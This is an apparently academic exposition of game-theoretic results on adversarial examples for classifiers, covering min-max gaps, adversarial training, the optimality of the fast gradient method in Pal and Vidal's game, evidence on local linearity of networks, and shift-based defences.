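In the infinite game, the inequality is strict if some deterministic classifier $h_1$ attains the min-max value $V$. By Theorem 2 of Pinot and colleagues, a suitable random choice between $h_1$ and a second classifier $h_2$ then has a worst-case score $V'$ below $V$. Against any fixed attack map, the random choice scores at most $V'$. That score is a weighted average of the scores of $h_1$ and $h_2$, so at least one of these classifiers also scores at most $V'$. No attack map can therefore guarantee more than $V'$, so the max-min value is below $V$.

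Theorem 2 assumes a classifier with a strip, so it does not cover constant classifiers. If a constant classifier attains the min-max value, that value is the share $p$ of the less common label. An attack map $\phi$ scores only $p - \lambda\,\Omega(\phi)$ against this classifier, so it can guarantee nearly $p$ only if it leaves the inputs almost unchanged. But if each label is strictly more probable than the other in some region, which Theorem 1 also requires, another classifier has an error rate below $p$ on unchanged inputs. The inequality is therefore strict in this case too.

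The Gaussian example meets the condition. Under the mass penalty, the attacker's best score can be written as a weighted average of two error rates:

$$\max_\phi S(h,\phi) = \lambda\,R(h) + (1-\lambda)\,\max_\phi R_{\mathrm{adv}}(h,\phi).$$

With a budget of 0.5, the sign of $x$ minimizes both the error rate without an attack and the error rate under the worst attack. The first is 0.159, the Bayes error. The second is 0.309, which no classifier can beat because it is the equilibrium value with free attacks. For $\lambda = 0.5$, the min-max value is the average of the two, 0.234, and the sign of $x$ attains it.

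An attacker who has to commit first can guarantee at most 0.188. If the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between the sign of $x$ and the flipped classifier, which reverses the output between −0.5 and 0.5, both classifiers get the +1 inputs below −0.5 wrong. These are 0.067 of the class. Another 0.242 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, where exactly one classifier gets each input wrong. Each of these inputs contributes 0.5 if the attacker leaves it alone and at most 1 − 0.5 after the penalty if the attacker moves it. The +1 inputs above 0.5 contribute nothing, because an allowed move can fool only one of the classifiers and the penalty cancels the gain. The average score on the +1 inputs is therefore at most 0.067 + 0.5 × 0.242 = 0.188, and by symmetry the same holds for the −1 inputs. So against every attack map, at least one of the two classifiers keeps the score at or below 0.188.

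Theorem 1 implies that if an attack is optimal against some classifier, another classifier does better against that attack. Pinot and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that an attack that succeeds against every classifier cannot be the best attack on any single one, but a strict inequality does not imply this. In matching pennies, for example, the gap is as wide as possible, yet showing heads is both a max-min strategy for Even and the best reply to heads.

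### Transfer attacks in practice

The max-min problem sets a stricter standard for attacks than transferability usually does, because the defender chooses the classifier after learning the attack map, whereas real transfer attacks target models that already exist. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) measures a transfer attack by its average failure rate over a distribution of target models. By this measure, the flipped classifier's ability to defeat an attack matters only if people deploy classifiers like it.

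An attack's success depends partly on which models the attacker expects to face. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* reports that one attack on CIFAR10 raised the error rate of defended models by 3.40 percentage points when the attacker used an undefended substitute, and by 17.19 points with a defended one. Not knowing the target can therefore weaken an attack, but this happens because trained models differ, not because perturbations are penalized.

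When attacks carry no penalty, the max-min and min-max values can be equal, and an attacker may then lose nothing by committing first. Frank and Niles-Weed use this to explain why attacks transfer. For the losses they study, every max-min attack is also a best attack on every worst-case optimal classifier, and some of these attacks do not depend on which loss the defender minimizes. They therefore suggest that adversarial examples are a property of the data distribution more than of a particular model, and they expect such an attack to work on any network that is close to optimal. How to compute one is an open problem. If the penalty is small, the gap between the two values is also small, because it is at most the penalty on the equilibrium attack.

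The gap can also disappear if the players randomize. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) relies on this in a game between computationally limited attackers and defenders, where the defender may also flag an input as adversarial. Because the order of moves doesn't affect the game's value when players randomize, the paper can use the game to prove a dichotomy between transferable attacks and adversarial defences.

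### Retraining against a fixed attack

The second consequence, according to Pinot and colleagues, is that adversarial training "will never achieve a perfect defense". They describe the method as computing an effective attack and then training the classifier on the attacked inputs. They argue that this could work fully only if the attack remained optimal after training, and by Theorem 1 it never does.

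Under its assumptions about the data, Theorem 1 proves that no classifier is a best response to the best attack on it. If the defender retrains perfectly against some attack, a better attack on the new classifier must exist, though the theorem does not quantify the improvement. Even an equilibrium would not necessarily make the defence perfect. When attacks are not penalised, the Gaussian example has an equilibrium in which the classifier still gets 30.9% of inputs wrong.

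If the classifier and the attacker take turns choosing exact best responses, repeated retraining cannot reach a pair of strategies at which both stop, because that pair would be an equilibrium. The theorem does not determine whether the classifiers cycle, get steadily worse as in the Gaussian example, or approach a limit where the remaining gains are negligible. It also does not describe training by small gradient steps.

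Conversely, an equilibrium does not guarantee that training converges. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a game with payoff $xy$, where one player picks $x$ to minimize it and the other picks $y$ to maximize it. The equilibrium is at $(0,0)$. If both players take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, the new point is $(x-\eta y,\; y+\eta x)$, and

$$(x-\eta y)^2 + (y+\eta x)^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

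Each step therefore takes the players farther from the equilibrium. Non-convergence has also been proved in a case with robust linear classifiers. Training can converge in other games. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) studies a game in which a generator produces inputs for a classifier that has to detect harmful text. The payoff is concave for one player and convex for the other, and with a suitable regularization parameter the proposed updates converge to the equilibrium at a linear rate.

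### The best classifier for a defender who commits first

Pinot and colleagues ask whether some deterministic classifier "ensures optimal robustness against any adversarial attack", and they answer no. This is correct if the classifier has to be the best reply to every attack, because such a classifier and the best attack on it would form an equilibrium, which Theorem 1 rules out.

A defender who deploys a classifier and then faces attacks on it needs only a worst-case optimal classifier, one with the lowest possible score under the best attack on it. Theorem 1 does not rule this out, and in the Gaussian example the sign of $x$ is such a classifier. (A randomized defence can sometimes guarantee less than any deterministic one.)

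Recent work on other games separates the two ideas in the same way. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) evaluates a learner against the best payoff that a deterministic player can guarantee, which is defined whether or not the game has a pure equilibrium. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) uses the Stackelberg equilibrium for games in which one player moves first. In the classification game, this equilibrium pairs a worst-case optimal classifier with a best attack on it.

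Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists under weaker conditions. Their attacker picks a distribution near the training data, and the defender picks a model's parameters from a compact set. The equilibrium exists if the loss does not grow too fast with the input, never jumps down at a limit of inputs and never jumps up at a limit of parameters. To prove that the max-min and min-max values are equal, they also assume that the loss is convex in the parameters, which is generally false for neural networks. The existence result covers common training losses such as cross-entropy, which penalizes a classifier for giving the true label a low probability, but not the error rate in Pinot and colleagues' game, because the error rate can jump up when a sequence of classifiers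 converges.

### What adversarial training optimizes

Standard adversarial training is designed to find a worst-case optimal classifier. As Frank and Niles-Weed describe it, the algorithm computes adversarial examples for the current model, updates the model by a gradient step, and repeats. Each attack stays fixed for only one small step, so the model doesn't have time to become a best response to it. By Danskin's theorem, if the loss is smooth and the best attack is unique, the gradient on the attacked inputs is also the gradient of the worst-case loss.

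The difference shows up in the Gaussian example even if the defender can only choose a threshold. Full retraining against the best attack on threshold 0 moves the threshold to 0.5. This lowers the error rate against the old attack from 0.309 to 0.188 but raises the attacker's best score from 0.234 to 0.259. A defender who recomputes the attack for every threshold they consider would stay at 0.

Theorem 1 therefore matters in practice mostly for testing. A defence can look much stronger than it is if researchers test it only against the attack it was trained on, so they need to compute a new attack for the final model. Pinot and colleagues do this in their experiments.

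Frank and Niles-Weed suggest a different training method that optimizes the classifier and the attack together, as many min-max algorithms do. They justify this by noting that the max-min and min-max values are equal when attacks carry no penalty. This reasoning is weaker when a substantial penalty separates the two values, because there may be no pair of strategies that is stable for both players.

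### Does the attacker maximize the right loss?

In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey attributes the problem with adversarial training to a different cause, the surrogate loss. Training algorithms replace the error rate with a surrogate, usually cross-entropy, that is an upper bound on the error after suitable scaling. Minimizing this bound makes sense for the defender because it also limits the error. The attacker has no such guarantee, because a perturbation can increase the bound without causing an error.

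Suppose there are ten classes and the first is correct. One perturbation makes the model give the first class a probability of 0.11, the second 0.09 and the others 0.10 each. The model is still right, but the cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.11 = 2.21$. Another perturbation produces probabilities of 0.49 for the first class and 0.51 for the second. The model is now wrong, but the cross-entropy is 0.71. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy would therefore choose the first perturbation, which doesn't cause an error.

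Robey's solution gives the attacker and defender different objectives. For each wrong class, the attacker looks for the perturbation that maximizes the model's score for that class minus its score for the true class, then uses the perturbation with the largest difference. A positive difference means the model makes an error. The defender still minimizes cross-entropy on the resulting inputs. The game is no longer zero-sum, but the defender still commits first, so the method does not depend on a pure equilibrium.

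This objection does not apply to the two-class game of Pinot and colleagues. With two classes, the cross-entropy increases exactly when the wrong class's score minus the right class's score increases, so maximizing either one gives the same perturbation.

Robey also reports that the new method eliminates robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls as training continues, and attributes the overfitting to the surrogate. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the limited number of training images. In their CIFAR10 experiments, standard adversarial training reached 52.9% accuracy under attack and then fell to 45.2%. Correcting for sampling error shrank the decline from 7.8 to 3.4 percentage points and left the final accuracy at 48.6%. Since some decline remained, sampling error may not be the only cause. Neither explanation involves the lack of an equilibrium, and sampling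 error cannot occur in Pinot and colleagues' game, where both players know the true distribution.

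## Why the gradient attack is always optimal against a fixed, locally linear classifier

In the game of Pal and Vidal, the classifier $f$ is fixed, so the defender cannot change the decision boundary. The classifier's output $\operatorname{sgn}(f(x))$ defines the true label of every input, so it makes no errors without an attack. The attacker adds a perturbation $a(x)$ that can depend on the input, and the defender adds the same vector $v$ to every input. Both vectors have a Euclidean length of at most $\varepsilon$, and neither player incurs a penalty. The classifier then labels $x + a(x) + v$. Under these rules, one attack is at least as good as any other, whatever the defender does.

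The players move at the same time. For each input, the attacker receives

$$u_A(x,a(x),v) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \operatorname{sgn} f_L(x+a(x)+v) \neq \operatorname{sgn} f_L(x),\\ -1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the defender receives the opposite amount. The function $f_L$ is the linear approximation of $f$ around the input,

$$f_L(x') = f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot(x'-x).$$

The region where the classifier is linear must include every point within $2\varepsilon$ of $x$, because each player can move the input by $\varepsilon$. If a share $s$ of the inputs changes label, the attacker's average payoff is $2s-1$, so the attacker is maximizing the error rate.

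Pal and Vidal give two reasons for allowing the defender only one vector. Defences that process inputs before classification usually treat all inputs alike, and the defender sees only the perturbed input, not the original or its label. A reviewer of their paper objected that many such defences, for example median filters, make changes that depend on the input.

### The shifts that protect an input

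Let $y = \operatorname{sgn}(f(x))$ be the true label. The classifier is right about the moved input as long as $y f_L$ is not negative there. After both moves, this quantity is

$$y f_L(x+a+v) = y\big(f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot v\big) + y\,\nabla f(x)\cdot a.$$

The attacker controls only the last term. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at least $-\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|$, and it reaches this minimum when $a$ has the full length $\varepsilon$ and points straight against $y\nabla f(x)$. The lowest value that the attacker can force is therefore

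$$m(x,v) = y\big(f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot v\big) - \varepsilon\,\|\nabla f(x)\|.$$

If $m(x,v)$ is zero or more, no allowed attack can change the label of $x$. The robust set $R(x)$ consists of all the shifts with this property:

$$R(x) = \{v : \|v\|\le\varepsilon \text{ and } m(x,v)\ge 0\}.$$

This is Lemma 1 of Pal and Vidal. The formula counts a point exactly on the boundary as correctly classified. Pinot and colleagues use the opposite convention, which would make the inequality strict, but the argument below would still work.

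Dividing by the length of the gradient turns the condition into one about distances. Let $r = |f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$ be the distance from $x$ to the boundary of the linear approximation, and let $n = y\nabla f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|$ be the unit vector pointing directly away from that boundary. Then $v$ is in the robust set exactly when

$$r + n\cdot v \ge \varepsilon.$$

The shifted input must still be on its own side of the boundary and at least $\varepsilon$ from it. If $r$ is at least $2\varepsilon$, every allowed shift satisfies this, including one straight towards the boundary. If $r$ equals $\varepsilon$, half of the allowed shifts do. As $r$ approaches zero, the robust set shrinks towards the single vector $\varepsilon n$, but it never becomes empty. The defender could therefore protect any one input by shifting it directly away from the boundary, but it must use the same shift for every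 input, and different inputs may need different shifts.

### One attack for every defence

The perturbation that achieves the minimum is the Fast Gradient Method (FGM):

$$a_{\mathrm{FGM}}(x) = -\varepsilon\, y\,\frac{\nabla f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}.$$

The formula does not contain $v$. The table shows why for the classifier $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2$ and an input at $(0.3,\,0.15)$ with the label +1. The budget is 0.5, so FGM adds $(-0.3,\,-0.4)$. For comparison, another attack moves the input straight down by 0.5. Each entry is the value of $f$ at the final point, and a negative value means the input is misclassified.

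| Defensive shift | No attack | Straight down | FGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 2.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| (0.5, 0) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| (0.3, −0.4) | 0.8 | −1.2 | −1.7 |

Each shift changes all three values in its row by the same amount, so FGM's value is always 0.5 below that of the other attack. A shift changes the input's distance from the boundary but not the direction of the shortest path to it. With the shift $(0.5,\,0)$, which is in the robust set, every attack fails, including FGM.

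Lemma 2 states this for all defences, including random ones. For every input, every shift and every attack $a$,

$$u_A(x,a_{\mathrm{FGM}}(x),v) \;\ge\; u_A(x,a(x),v).$$

If the defender draws $v$ at random, the inequality holds for each possible draw and therefore on average. Averaging over the inputs, or over a random choice of attack, preserves it too. FGM is thus a best response to every defence, which makes it a (weakly) dominant strategy in game theory terms. The attacker would gain nothing from predicting the defender's shift, or even seeing it, before choosing the attack.

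Pal and Vidal prove the lemma geometrically. If some attack changes the label, the attacker can rotate it towards the FGM direction without losing the change. Their description fits inputs that are still on their own side of the boundary after the shift. The inequality also covers an input that the defender's shift has already pushed across, where FGM pushes it further into the wrong side. (If the gradient is zero, FGM is undefined, but then $f_L$ is constant and all attacks are equally useless.)

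An equilibrium strategy need not be dominant, and in matching pennies neither player has a dominant strategy. In the game of Pinot and colleagues, the defender can move or bend the boundary, so an attack direction that works against one classifier can fail against another.

The result also requires that attacks carry no penalty. With the mass penalty, the attacker in the example should leave the input alone if the defender plays the shift $(0.5,\,0)$, because no attack succeeds, but should move it if the defender plays $(0,\,0)$. No single attack is therefore best against both shifts.

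The proof would still work if the shift depended on the original input, because the proof compares attacks for one input and one shift at a time. It would fail if the shift depended on the perturbed input, as with the reviewer's median filter, because the attack could then change the defender's move.

### Other ways to measure the budget

Pal and Vidal state their lemmas for Euclidean budgets, but a short derivation extends them to any norm. The only step that uses the Euclidean norm is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For a general norm, the dual norm takes its place:

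$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|a\|\le 1} w\cdot a.$$

This is the largest change that a perturbation of size 1 can cause in a linear function with coefficients $w$. The lowest value the attacker can force becomes

$$m(x,v) = y\big(f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot v\big) - \varepsilon\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_*,$$

and the attack that achieves it still does not depend on $v$. The attacker's and defender's budgets could also differ, since $\varepsilon$ in this formula is only the attacker's. Without a defence, the attacker needs a budget of at least $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|_*$ to reach the boundary. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls this quantity the robust radius when the classifier is linear.

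If the budget limits the change to each coordinate separately, the best choice is to move every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers $y f_L$. The dual norm is then the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and the optimal attack is

$$a(x) = -\varepsilon\,y\,\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla f(x)),$$

with the sign taken coordinate by coordinate. This is the Fast Gradient Sign Method. In the example it adds $(-0.5,\,-0.5)$ and lowers $f$ by $0.5\times(3+4) = 3.5$, compared with 2.5 for FGM. Its perturbation is also longer in Euclidean terms, at 0.71.

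More generally, suppose the budget applies to the norm $\|a\|_p = (\sum_i |a_i|^p)^{1/p}$ with $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity. The dual norm has the same form, with an exponent $q$ such that $1/p + 1/q = 1$. With $w = \nabla f(x)$, the best attack has the coordinates

$$a_i = -\varepsilon\,y\,\operatorname{sgn}(w_i)\,\frac{|w_i|^{q-1}}{\|w\|_q^{q-1}}.$$

*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) gives the same vector, which attains the dual norm. For $p = 2$ it is the fast gradient method (FGM) perturbation, and as $p$ grows it approaches the sign method's perturbation.

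The sign method comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They used the gradient of the training loss instead of the gradient of $f$, but the attack is the same for two-class logistic regression because the two gradients lie along the same line. They pointed out that the method is exact for this model. On handwritten 3s and 7s, it raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99% with a budget of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

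Goodfellow and colleagues also used the formula to explain why tiny changes can have a large effect. If a linear function has $d$ coordinates and coefficients of average size $c$, the attack changes its value by $\varepsilon c d$. This change grows with the number of coordinates, even though no coordinate changes by more than $\varepsilon$. For a CIFAR image with 3,072 coordinates and a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.031$, it is about $95c$. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable for the same reason.

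### When the linear approximation gives the right labels

The lemmas are exact for the game as defined, because the payoff uses $f_L$. They apply to the real classifier $f$ only if $f$ and $f_L$ assign the same labels wherever the two players can move the input. Pal and Vidal say this holds if no data lie within $2\varepsilon$ of a curved part of the boundary.

Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its decision boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at edges. Pal and Vidal argue that local linearity is a reasonable assumption for these networks because it fails only near these edges, which they describe as a set of measure zero.

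A reviewer of Pal and Vidal's paper pointed out that although the intersections have measure zero, the region within $2\varepsilon$ of them does not. Suppose two perpendicular hyperplanes cross at the centre of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and the attack budget $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. Then 39% of the inputs lie within $2\varepsilon$ of the intersection, however many dimensions the space has. According to the reviewer, Pal and Vidal replied that the extent of this region is an open research question. The meta-review found the validity of some theoretical assumptions "not convincingly presented".

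Two parallel boundaries less than $2\varepsilon$ apart are enough to violate the local linearity assumption, even though they never intersect. For example, ReLU units can compute $f(x) = 0.3-|x|$, which is positive between −0.3 and 0.3. For an input at 0.1, the linear approximation is $0.3-x$, which has only the boundary at 0.3. With a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the approximation's robust set contains the shift −0.35, which moves the input to −0.25. FGM then moves it right to 0.25, where the label is still correct, but an attack to the left would move it to −0.75 and cause an error. The shift is therefore not robust for the real classifier, and FGM is not a best response to it.

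FGM can still be nearly optimal even if the approximation is imperfect. Suppose $f$ and $f_L$ never differ by more than $\eta$ within $2\varepsilon$ of $x$. If some attack makes $yf$ negative, then $m(x,v)$ must be below $\eta$. If FGM fails, $m(x,v)$ must be at least $-\eta$. So another attack can succeed where FGM fails only if $-\eta \le m(x,v) < \eta$. If few inputs are in this range, FGM is close to a best response.

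### Evidence from trained networks

Pal and Vidal cite "ample empirical evidence" of local linearity but conclude only that their assumptions partially hold for modern classifiers. Their main evidence is a set of plots by Warde-Farley and Goodfellow for a network trained on CIFAR10. Each plot shows the predicted class in a plane through one image, spanned by the FGM direction and a random direction perpendicular to it. The class boundaries in these planes are roughly straight.

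A plane of this kind is weak evidence about a space with thousands of dimensions, because a random direction can easily miss the few directions in which the boundary curves strongly. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (2018) describes the earlier evidence as showing that the boundary is approximately flat along random directions, but the players in the game choose their directions deliberately.

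One of the works cited in support also contains some contrary evidence. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) studied single vectors that change the labels of most images when added to all of them. They compared flat and curved models of the boundary and found that the flat model could not fully explain why deep networks are so vulnerable to these vectors. In certain directions, the networks' boundaries curved in the same way around many different images. This matters for the game because the defender also adds one vector to every image, though for the opposite purpose.

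Several groups have measured how far the linear approximation extends. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) gives a formula for the radius within which a ReLU network is certain to be exactly linear. The radius is the smallest ratio, across all units, of the absolute value of a unit's input to the length of that input's gradient. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) reports that, in networks trained on handwritten digits, the average distance to the edge of a linear region multiplied by the number of units was roughly 0.4 to 1.5. For a network with 192 units, that is a distance of about 0.002 to 0.008.

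Crossing into another linear region would matter little if the gradient stayed nearly the same. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured how much it changes by computing every linear region on the straight line from an image to the image produced by the sign attack. The line crossed many regions, and the gradients along it differed from the starting gradient by more than 250% on average. The attack direction also crossed more regions than a random direction. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) similarly reports that, on CIFAR10, the error of the linear approximation was much larger in the direction of the sign attack than in random directions.

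The most recent measurements come from *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026), which studied seven image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. It recorded the perturbation size at which an encoder's response first differed from the linear prediction by more than 10%. In random directions, the median size was between 0.05 and 0.31 brightness steps, depending on the encoder. With the common budget of 8 steps, the approximation in the game would have to hold for perturbations of up to 16 steps.

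Szymkowiak and colleagues also tested DeepFool, an attack that finds the nearest boundary of the linear approximation and moves the image 2% farther than the distance to it. If the classifier were linear, the first move would change every label. On four ImageNet classifiers, it changed only 8.5% to 39.4% of them. But the median first move was only 0.06 to 0.13 brightness steps. An FGM attack with a budget of 8 steps goes much farther, so it can change the label even if the estimated distance is wrong. Lemma 2 is wrong for a real network only when another attack succeeds where FGM fails. This happened with the network of He and colleagues, which resisted the one-step attack but not a multi-step one. It could not happen with two classes and a classifier that is linear within the budget.

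Adversarial training appears to make networks more linear by some measures but not by others. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) reports that the training loss becomes more linear in the input when the attacks used in training take more gradient steps. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) also finds that adversarially trained networks are significantly more linear around the data. But Szymkowiak and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks still departed from linearity at 0.20 to 0.23 brightness steps, about the same as networks trained without attacks.

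These findings are compatible because the two earlier papers measure the absolute error of the approximation, while Szymkowiak and colleagues compare the response with the predicted change. Across the training budgets they tested, the mean squared predicted change fell by a factor of about 1,700, so an error that is large relative to the prediction can still be small in absolute terms. The game depends on how large the absolute error $\eta$ is compared with $m(x,v)$. Adversarially trained networks may therefore fit Pal and Vidal's model better than the relative measurements suggest.

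## The defence that matches the gradient attack, and how it performs

In Pal and Vidal's game, FGM is a best response to every defence, so the defender only needs to find the shift that protects the most inputs against FGM. That shift and FGM form an equilibrium.

### The share of inputs that a shift protects

Let $s(v)$ be the share of inputs whose robust set contains the shift $v$:

$$s(v) = \Pr[\,v \in R(X)\,].$$

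(Pal and Vidal write $\phi$ for this function, the symbol that Pinot and colleagues use for an attack map.) FGM fails on an input exactly when $v$ is in its robust set, so against FGM the defender receives +1 on a share $s(v)$ of the inputs and −1 on the rest. This gives an average payoff of

$$s(v) - (1 - s(v)) = 2s(v) - 1.$$

The best fixed shift is a $v^*$ that maximizes $s$. A defender who draws the shift at random receives the average of $2s(v)-1$ over the draws. This average is at most $2s(v^*)-1$, with equality exactly when the draw is a maximizer with probability 1. So any maximizer of $s$, and any random choice among the maximizers, is a best response to FGM (Lemma 3 of Pal and Vidal). Since FGM is also a best response to all of these defences, FGM and any such defence form an equilibrium (Theorem 1). The attacker's payoff is $1-2s(v^*)$, which corresponds to an error rate of $1-s(v^*)$.

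Pal and Vidal assume without proof that $s$ has a maximum. It does, because the condition for a robust shift is a weak inequality. If a sequence of robust shifts for an input converges, its limit is also robust for that input, so $s$ can jump up at a limit but not down. A function with this property attains its maximum on a closed ball.

The defence in Theorem 1 draws uniformly from all the maximizers, but Pal and Vidal point out that a single fixed maximizer works just as well. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium.

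Pal and Vidal add that the defender wins on every input if $s(v^*) = 1$ and the attacker does if $s(v^*) = 0$. The second case cannot occur. Every input off the boundary has a robust set with positive volume, because the full-length shift directly away from the boundary is robust, and so are all allowed shifts close enough to it. The average of $s$ over all allowed shifts is therefore positive, and so is its maximum, $s(v^*)$.

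### Two examples with a budget of 1

Let the classifier on the plane be $f(x) = x_1$. Suppose 60% of the inputs are at $(0.5,\,0)$, with the label +1, and 40% are at $(-0.5,\,0)$, with the label −1. All of them are 0.5 from the boundary, so without a defence FGM changes every label. A shift protects the +1 inputs if they end up at least 1 from the boundary on their own side, which requires $v_1 \ge 0.5$. The −1 inputs require $v_1 \le -0.5$. Hence

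$$s(v) = \begin{cases} 0.6 & \text{if } v_1 \ge 0.5,\\ 0.4 & \text{if } v_1 \le -0.5,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The defender does best by protecting the 60% and giving up the rest, for example with the shift $(0.5,\,0)$. The attacker's payoff is then $1 - 2\times 0.6 = -0.2$.

The shift $(0.7,\,0)$ does equally well against FGM, but it moves the −1 inputs to 0.2, where the classifier misclassifies them even without an attack. The shift $(0.5,\,0)$ moves them only onto the boundary, which still counts as correct in this game. Almost all maximizers have $v_1$ above 0.5, so a uniform choice among them would nearly always misclassify 40% of unattacked inputs. One reviewer of Pal and Vidal's paper asked whether the framework avoids defences that harm unattacked inputs. It does not, because the equilibrium payoff depends only on what happens under attack.

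Shifting one class away from the boundary shifts the other towards it, because adding $v$ to every input has the same effect as moving the boundary by $-v$. A shift can still protect both classes if one is farther from the boundary than it needs to be. For example, if the +1 inputs were at 1.5 instead of 0.5, the shift $(-0.5,\,0)$ would leave both classes at distance 1 from the boundary. For a classifier that is linear everywhere, a single shift can make two inputs with opposite labels robust only if their distances from the boundary add up to at least $2\varepsilon$.

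Classifiers that are only locally linear give the defender more options. Suppose two equally likely inputs have the label +1 and a score of 0.5, and the gradients at these inputs are the perpendicular unit vectors $(1,\,0)$ and $(0,\,1)$. (This is possible if the boundary turns a corner far away from both.) The first input requires $v_1 \ge 0.5$ and the second requires $v_2 \ge 0.5$. The shift $(0.5,\,0.5)$ satisfies both conditions, and its length of 0.71 is within the budget, so $s(v^*) = 1$ and the attacker's payoff is −1.

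With enough inputs of this kind, the defender's budget is too small to protect them all. For $k$ mutually perpendicular gradients, the shift needs a component of 0.5 in each of $k$ directions, so its length is at least $0.5\sqrt{k}$, which exceeds the budget of 1 when $k > 4$. With five equally likely inputs, the defender can protect only four. If the inputs are very close to the boundary, each one takes up nearly the whole budget, and the defender can protect only one of the $k$. Therefore $s(v^*)$ can be arbitrarily close to zero, though it never reaches zero.

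### Why "randomized smoothing" is a misleading name

Pal and Vidal call their defence randomized smoothing. They note that it does not use the usual Gaussian noise, but a reviewer still found the name misleading. In the usual method, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed, the classifier labels many noisy copies of the input, and the defender outputs the most common label. With two classes, if the more common label has probability $p$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, no perturbation shorter than

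$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the output. Here $\Phi$ is the distribution function of a standard normal variable.

As Cohen and colleagues show, smoothing a linear classifier leaves it unchanged. If an input is at distance $r$ from the boundary, a noisy copy stays on the same side with probability $\Phi(r/\sigma)$. This is more than half, so the most common label is the original one. The guaranteed radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\Phi(r/\sigma)) = r$. In the example with $f(x) = x_1$, FGM would still change every label.

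Pal and Vidal conclude from Theorem 1 that defenders should choose the smoothing distribution to suit the classifier instead of using Gaussian noise that is the same in all directions. This is right for their own defence, which adds one shift and takes the resulting label. Cohen and colleagues' method takes a majority vote over many noisy copies, which the theorem does not cover, so the theorem gives no reason to change the noise in that method.

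The name may also have caused a misreading. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) describes the equilibrium defence as a uniform draw from all allowed shifts, whereas Pal and Vidal draw only from the maximizers of $s$. In the example with $f(x) = x_1$, a shift drawn uniformly from the disc of radius 1 has $v_1 \ge 0.5$ with probability 0.196, and $v_1 \le -0.5$ with the same probability. Each input is therefore safe only 19.6% of the time, whereas the best fixed shift protects 60% of inputs. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random shift almost never has such a large component in any given direction, so it would give almost no protection.

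Wu and colleagues tested uniform noise on CIFAR10 networks, limiting both the attack and the noise to 8 brightness steps. On one adversarially trained network, the noise raised accuracy from 53.6% to 69.3% against FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. Such an attack stops just past the decision boundary, so a small random change often undoes it. Against PGD, which takes repeated gradient steps within the limit, accuracy rose only from 55.8% to 56.0%. When an image had to survive all nine attacks to count as correct, accuracy was 53.1% without the noise and 53.0% with it. The attacker with the norm penalty in Pinot and colleagues' game also stops at the boundary, so random noise would hinder that attacker more than it would hinder FGM.

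### Estimating the best shift from a sample

In practice the defender does not know the input distribution and has to estimate $s$ from $n$ sample inputs. An input $x_i$ is safe under the shift $v$ if $m(x_i,v)$, the lowest value that the attacker can force, is zero or more. The estimate is the share of sample inputs that meet this condition:

$$s_n(v) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{m(x_i,v)\ge 0\}.$$

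Since $m(x_i,v)$ is linear in $v$, each condition holds on one side of a flat surface in the space of shifts. The defender looks for a shift in the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ that satisfies as many conditions as possible. A reviewer pointed out that maximizing the number of satisfied linear conditions is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known efficient method always finds the best answer.

Pal and Vidal therefore approximate the solution. The indicator in the formula jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful gradient, so they replace it with $m(x_i,v)$ cut off at 0 and 1. They improve $v$ by gradient steps and move it back into the ball whenever it leaves. The replacement never exceeds the indicator, so a high value guarantees that the shift protects many sample inputs.

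The result of this method depends on where the search starts, because an input whose $m$ is negative contributes nothing to the gradient. In both examples with a budget of 1, $m$ equals −0.5 for every input when the shift is zero, so a search that starts there never moves. In the first example, a search that starts at $(-0.6,\,0)$ gets a gradient only from the −1 inputs and ends at $(-1,\,0)$, which protects 40% of the inputs instead of 60%.

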